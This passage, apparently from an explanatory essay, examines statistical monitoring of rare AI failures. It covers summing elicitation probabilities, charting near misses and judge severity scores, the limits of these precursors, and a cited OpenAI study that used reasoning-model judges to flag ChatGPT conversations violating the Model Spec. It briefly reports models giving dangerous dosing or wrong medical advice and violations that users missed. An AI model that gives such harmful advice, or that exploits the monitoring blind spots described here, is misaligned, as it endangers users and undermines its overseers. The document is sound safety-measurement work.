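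Adding up the elicitation probabilities would use more of the data than taking the highest. The sum is the expected number of failures from those requests, so it doesn't depend on which answers the model happened to give. If the failures come from many requests with small probabilities, the sum varies much less than the count of observed failures. If they come from a few requests that fail almost every time, the two are nearly equal, and measuring the probabilities adds little.

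### Near misses and severity scores

Suppose the judge finds 1,000 near misses, such as answers that begin to give a dangerous dose and then stop, for every serious failure. If both always rise and fall in proportion, the company can chart near misses instead of failures. At an average of one failure a day, a 10 per cent rise would take about 900 days to reach 3 standard errors in the failure count. At 1,000 near misses a day, the same rise would take about one day. If near misses normally vary by 10 per cent from day to day, however, the rise is roughly one daily standard deviation, and an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1 would need about ten days to detect it.

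Checking that near misses are proportional to failures is much slower. Even if they were exactly proportional, the daily count of failures would vary mostly by chance, and its correlation with the daily count of near misses would be only about 0.1. That correlation would need about 1,000 days of data to reach 3 standard errors, so the company would still have to wait for failures to accumulate before it could tell whether near misses predict them.

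OpenAI counted about 1,000 moderate alerts and no severe ones. The rule of three allows anywhere from zero to three severe cases per 1,000 moderate alerts, and the true range is wider because many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. These counts cannot show whether a month with twice as many moderate alerts is twice as dangerous.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) provides some evidence from real users. OpenAI used reasoning models as judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood had worsened. Those conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the problems the judges found.

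A factor of two helps decide which conversations to read, but it is far too weak for a chart of rare failures. Suppose that users' mood worsens in 5 per cent of a million daily conversations, and that serious failures follow the same pattern as other violations. Nine more failures a day would add about 0.4 conversations with worsening mood to a daily count of 50,000, which varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 218. It would take about 7,000 years of data for the shift to reach 3 standard errors.

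Sheahan's judges also scored each problem from 0, for no misalignment, to 7, for the most severe. More capable judges agreed better with human experts' labels, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o3 ahead of o1. This supports charting severity scores, because a judge that can rank minor problems provides useful data even on days without failures. The test set contained more problematic behaviour than real traffic does, so it doesn't show how accurate the scores are when serious cases are one in a million. An operator who switches to a better judge will need a new baseline.

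The company could test its precursors on a less serious, more common failure. If one output in 1,000 gives slightly wrong medical advice, there are about 1,000 cases a day. Suppose near misses of this kind are equally common, and the underlying rates of both vary in proportion, by 10 per cent from day to day. The correlation between the daily counts would then be about 0.9, which the company could detect with a few weeks of data. A much lower correlation would be a good reason to drop the precursor. Even if the correlation were high, using the precursor for dangerous advice would still mean assuming that such advice becomes more frequent for the same reasons as slightly wrong advice.
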